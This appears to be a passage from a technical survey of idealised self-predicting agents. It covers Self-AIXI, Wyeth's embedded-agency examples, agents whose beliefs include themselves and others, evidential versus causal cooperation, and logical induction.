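Predicting one's own actions can also replace planning. AIXI searches through all its possible future actions at every step. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent, Self-AIXI, that optimises only its next action. Like AIXI, it has a weighted mixture of environments, but it also has a weighted mixture of policies it might be following. For each available action, it calculates the expected reward of taking that action now and then behaving as the mixture of policies predicts. It takes the action with the highest expected reward and treats this choice as further evidence about its policy. In the paper's experiments, a simplified Self-AIXI did better than a simplified AIXI in three test environments and equally well in two.

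Agents that plan their future actions and agents that predict them fail in different situations. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses a robot that cleans up a nuclear accident. Radiation in one room flips bits in the robot's circuits and makes it misbehave. If AIXI controlled the robot, it would keep going back, each time planning to behave properly, because AIXI chooses its future actions instead of predicting them. An agent that predicts its own behaviour can learn that it misbehaves in that room and stay out.

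By contrast, self-prediction leads to a worse result in Wyeth's "sink or swim" example. An agent on an island would like to reach a better one and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. AIXI plans to jump in and swim, which is worth 1. If a self-predicting agent starts out only 40 percent sure that it would swim, jumping is worth 0.4 to it, so it stays on its island and never gets the evidence that would change its mind.

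This is a problem for the claim that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. Catt and colleagues prove the claim on the assumption that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which they conjecture but do not prove. Wyeth objects that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it amounts to knowing that you would swim if you jumped into water, without ever having jumped. The proof also requires Self-AIXI's mixture of policies to include its own policy, and Catt and colleagues leave the choice of a suitable policy class to later work. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to provide such a class.

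Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the disputed assumption by making the agent occasionally act at random. If the agent has a grain of truth, it eventually performs within a small margin of the best possible. This standard counts only what is still possible from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has died also meets it. If the agent has two actions and chooses at random in one step out of a hundred, random choice alone selects each action once every 200 steps on average. If one action is always available and always fatal, the agent has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

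Kim and Lee also describe an agent that has no model of its environment and directly predicts the total reward that will follow each action. It still has to deal with self-reference, because that reward depends on its later actions, which depend on its predictions.

### Universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so its own actions change only its beliefs about its policy and give it no information about other agents. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe have hypotheses about whole universes, which include the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. Observations can therefore change such an agent's beliefs about itself, and its own actions can change its beliefs about others.

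Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents can have a grain of truth while their hypotheses include every computable universe. When the agents have a grain of truth, their predictions converge to the truth even if the other agents around them are also learning. Two such agents can predict each other consistently without working through every level of what each thinks the other thinks.

These agents also give more initial weight to universes whose inhabitants are alike. Shorter programs have more weight, and a universe that uses the same code for two agents has a shorter program than one that needs separate code for each. If each agent's code takes 1,000 bits, sharing it saves nearly 1,000 bits, and every bit saved doubles the weight. The agents therefore start out with some expectation that others will behave as they do in similar situations.

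This expectation can lead to cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs that Critch uses, suppose an agent assigns probability p to the other player making the same choice as it does. Its expected score is 2p if it cooperates, and p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p if it defects, so cooperating is better when p is above 3/4. Against an exact copy, p is 1, so cooperating brings 2 points and defecting brings 1. Programs that search for proofs about each other also cooperate, but they have to read each other's source code, while the agents described here need only beliefs in which the two choices are linked.

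Decision theorists have long disputed whether such beliefs are a good reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about what will happen. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about, and one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Whatever the copy does, defecting earns one point more than cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues favour the evidential view for agents that are part of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents follow the causal rule and would defect in this game. A reflective oracle is compatible with both rules, so self-prediction makes the linked beliefs possible but leads to cooperation only if the agent's decision rule gives them weight.

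The link between self and environment matters most at the beginning. Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle, the probabilities that separate beliefs about self and environment give to a history never differ by more than a constant factor from those that joint beliefs give. Either kind of agent can learn from long experience what the other kind assumed from the start, but two copies that play a game only once don't have that experience.

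Wyeth combines joint beliefs of this kind with one-step planning. The agent gives every finite history a probability above zero, so the expected value of an action it never takes can't be 0/0, whereas it could be in the five-and-ten problem. Wyeth leaves open what happens when the agent reads its own source code and the probability of some action becomes extremely small.

### Logical induction

All the agents so far can work out the consequences of their hypotheses without effort, or have an oracle that does it for them. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors published in 2016, is an ordinary algorithm, with no oracle, that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or refuted them. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for each of a growing number of sentences, as though a share in a sentence would pay 1 if the sentence is true. It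 chooses the prices so that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Sentences can also be about the algorithm's own prices. For each day n, there is a sentence that means "on day n, the price of this sentence is below one half". If its price that day were 0.4, the sentence would be true, and a trader who bought it would gain 0.6. If the price were 0.6, the sentence would be false, and a trader could profit by selling it. As n grows, the price on day n of that day's sentence approaches one half. A reflective oracle, when queried about the corresponding machine, gives each answer with probability exactly one half. A logical inductor instead has definite prices that are slightly too high on some days and slightly too low on others, in a pattern that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

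The algorithm also assigns probabilities to statements about its own later probabilities. In the long run, the probability it assigns to a sentence today agrees with the probability it expects to assign at a later date. It can therefore predict that it will have more information later without yet being able to determine what it will conclude.

Each day's prices take a finite time to compute, but far too long to be practical. There is also no general, computable limit on how many days the prices take to become accurate. If there were, a program could wait until a sentence's price was accurate and use it to tell provable sentences from refutable ones, which no program can do in general.

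Kusum compares the two approaches on calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the events to which it gives a probability of 70 percent occur. Kusum proves a form of this for the reflective predictor on every sequence. The general result for logical inductors is weaker. Their average error keeps returning close to zero, but it is guaranteed to stay there only with suitable feedback about past sentences. The results differ partly because the reflective predictor receives each bit before it has to predict the next one, while the answer to a mathematical question may come much later or not at all.

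### Programs, policies and hardware

The theories differ in what the agent represents about itself and in how much computation they take for granted.

| Theory | What it represents of the agent | Resources it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and colleagues' agents | The program, through its output probabilities | A reflective oracle, and a world program in which the action can vary |
| Joint AIXI | The sequence of actions | More computing power than any of its hypotheses has |
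| Self-AIXI | The policy | Exact calculation over all policies and environments, with a reflective oracle in Wyeth and colleagues' version |
| Meulemans and colleagues' agents | The policy, as part of a program for the whole universe | A relative of the reflective oracle |
| Kusum's predictor | Its own forecasts, which its hypotheses can use | A reflective oracle |
| Logical induction | Its own program, through sentences about its prices | Finite but impractical time each day, and unlimited memory over time |

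None of these theories models the agent's physical implementation. A hypothesis about a universe could describe the agent's chips and wiring, but it is judged only by how well it predicts actions and observations. The robot in the radioactive room can therefore learn that its actions go wrong there without representing the circuits that cause the errors.

These theories also assume that thinking uses no resources and has no physical side effects. Wyeth discusses an example by Nate Soares in which a box holds ten prizes. An agent may take one, or get all ten by running a long calculation that opens the box. A thermometer triggers the destruction of the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot. Soares argues that AIXI can't handle this situation, because it doesn't represent its thinking as something done by hardware. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI that controlled which calculations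 its computer ran would learn that some of them produce heat, as it would learn any other effect of its actions. That seems right, but it applies only to the approximation. The ideal agent has already done every calculation without using any resources, and Wyeth concedes that it would never need a calculator or a scratchpad.
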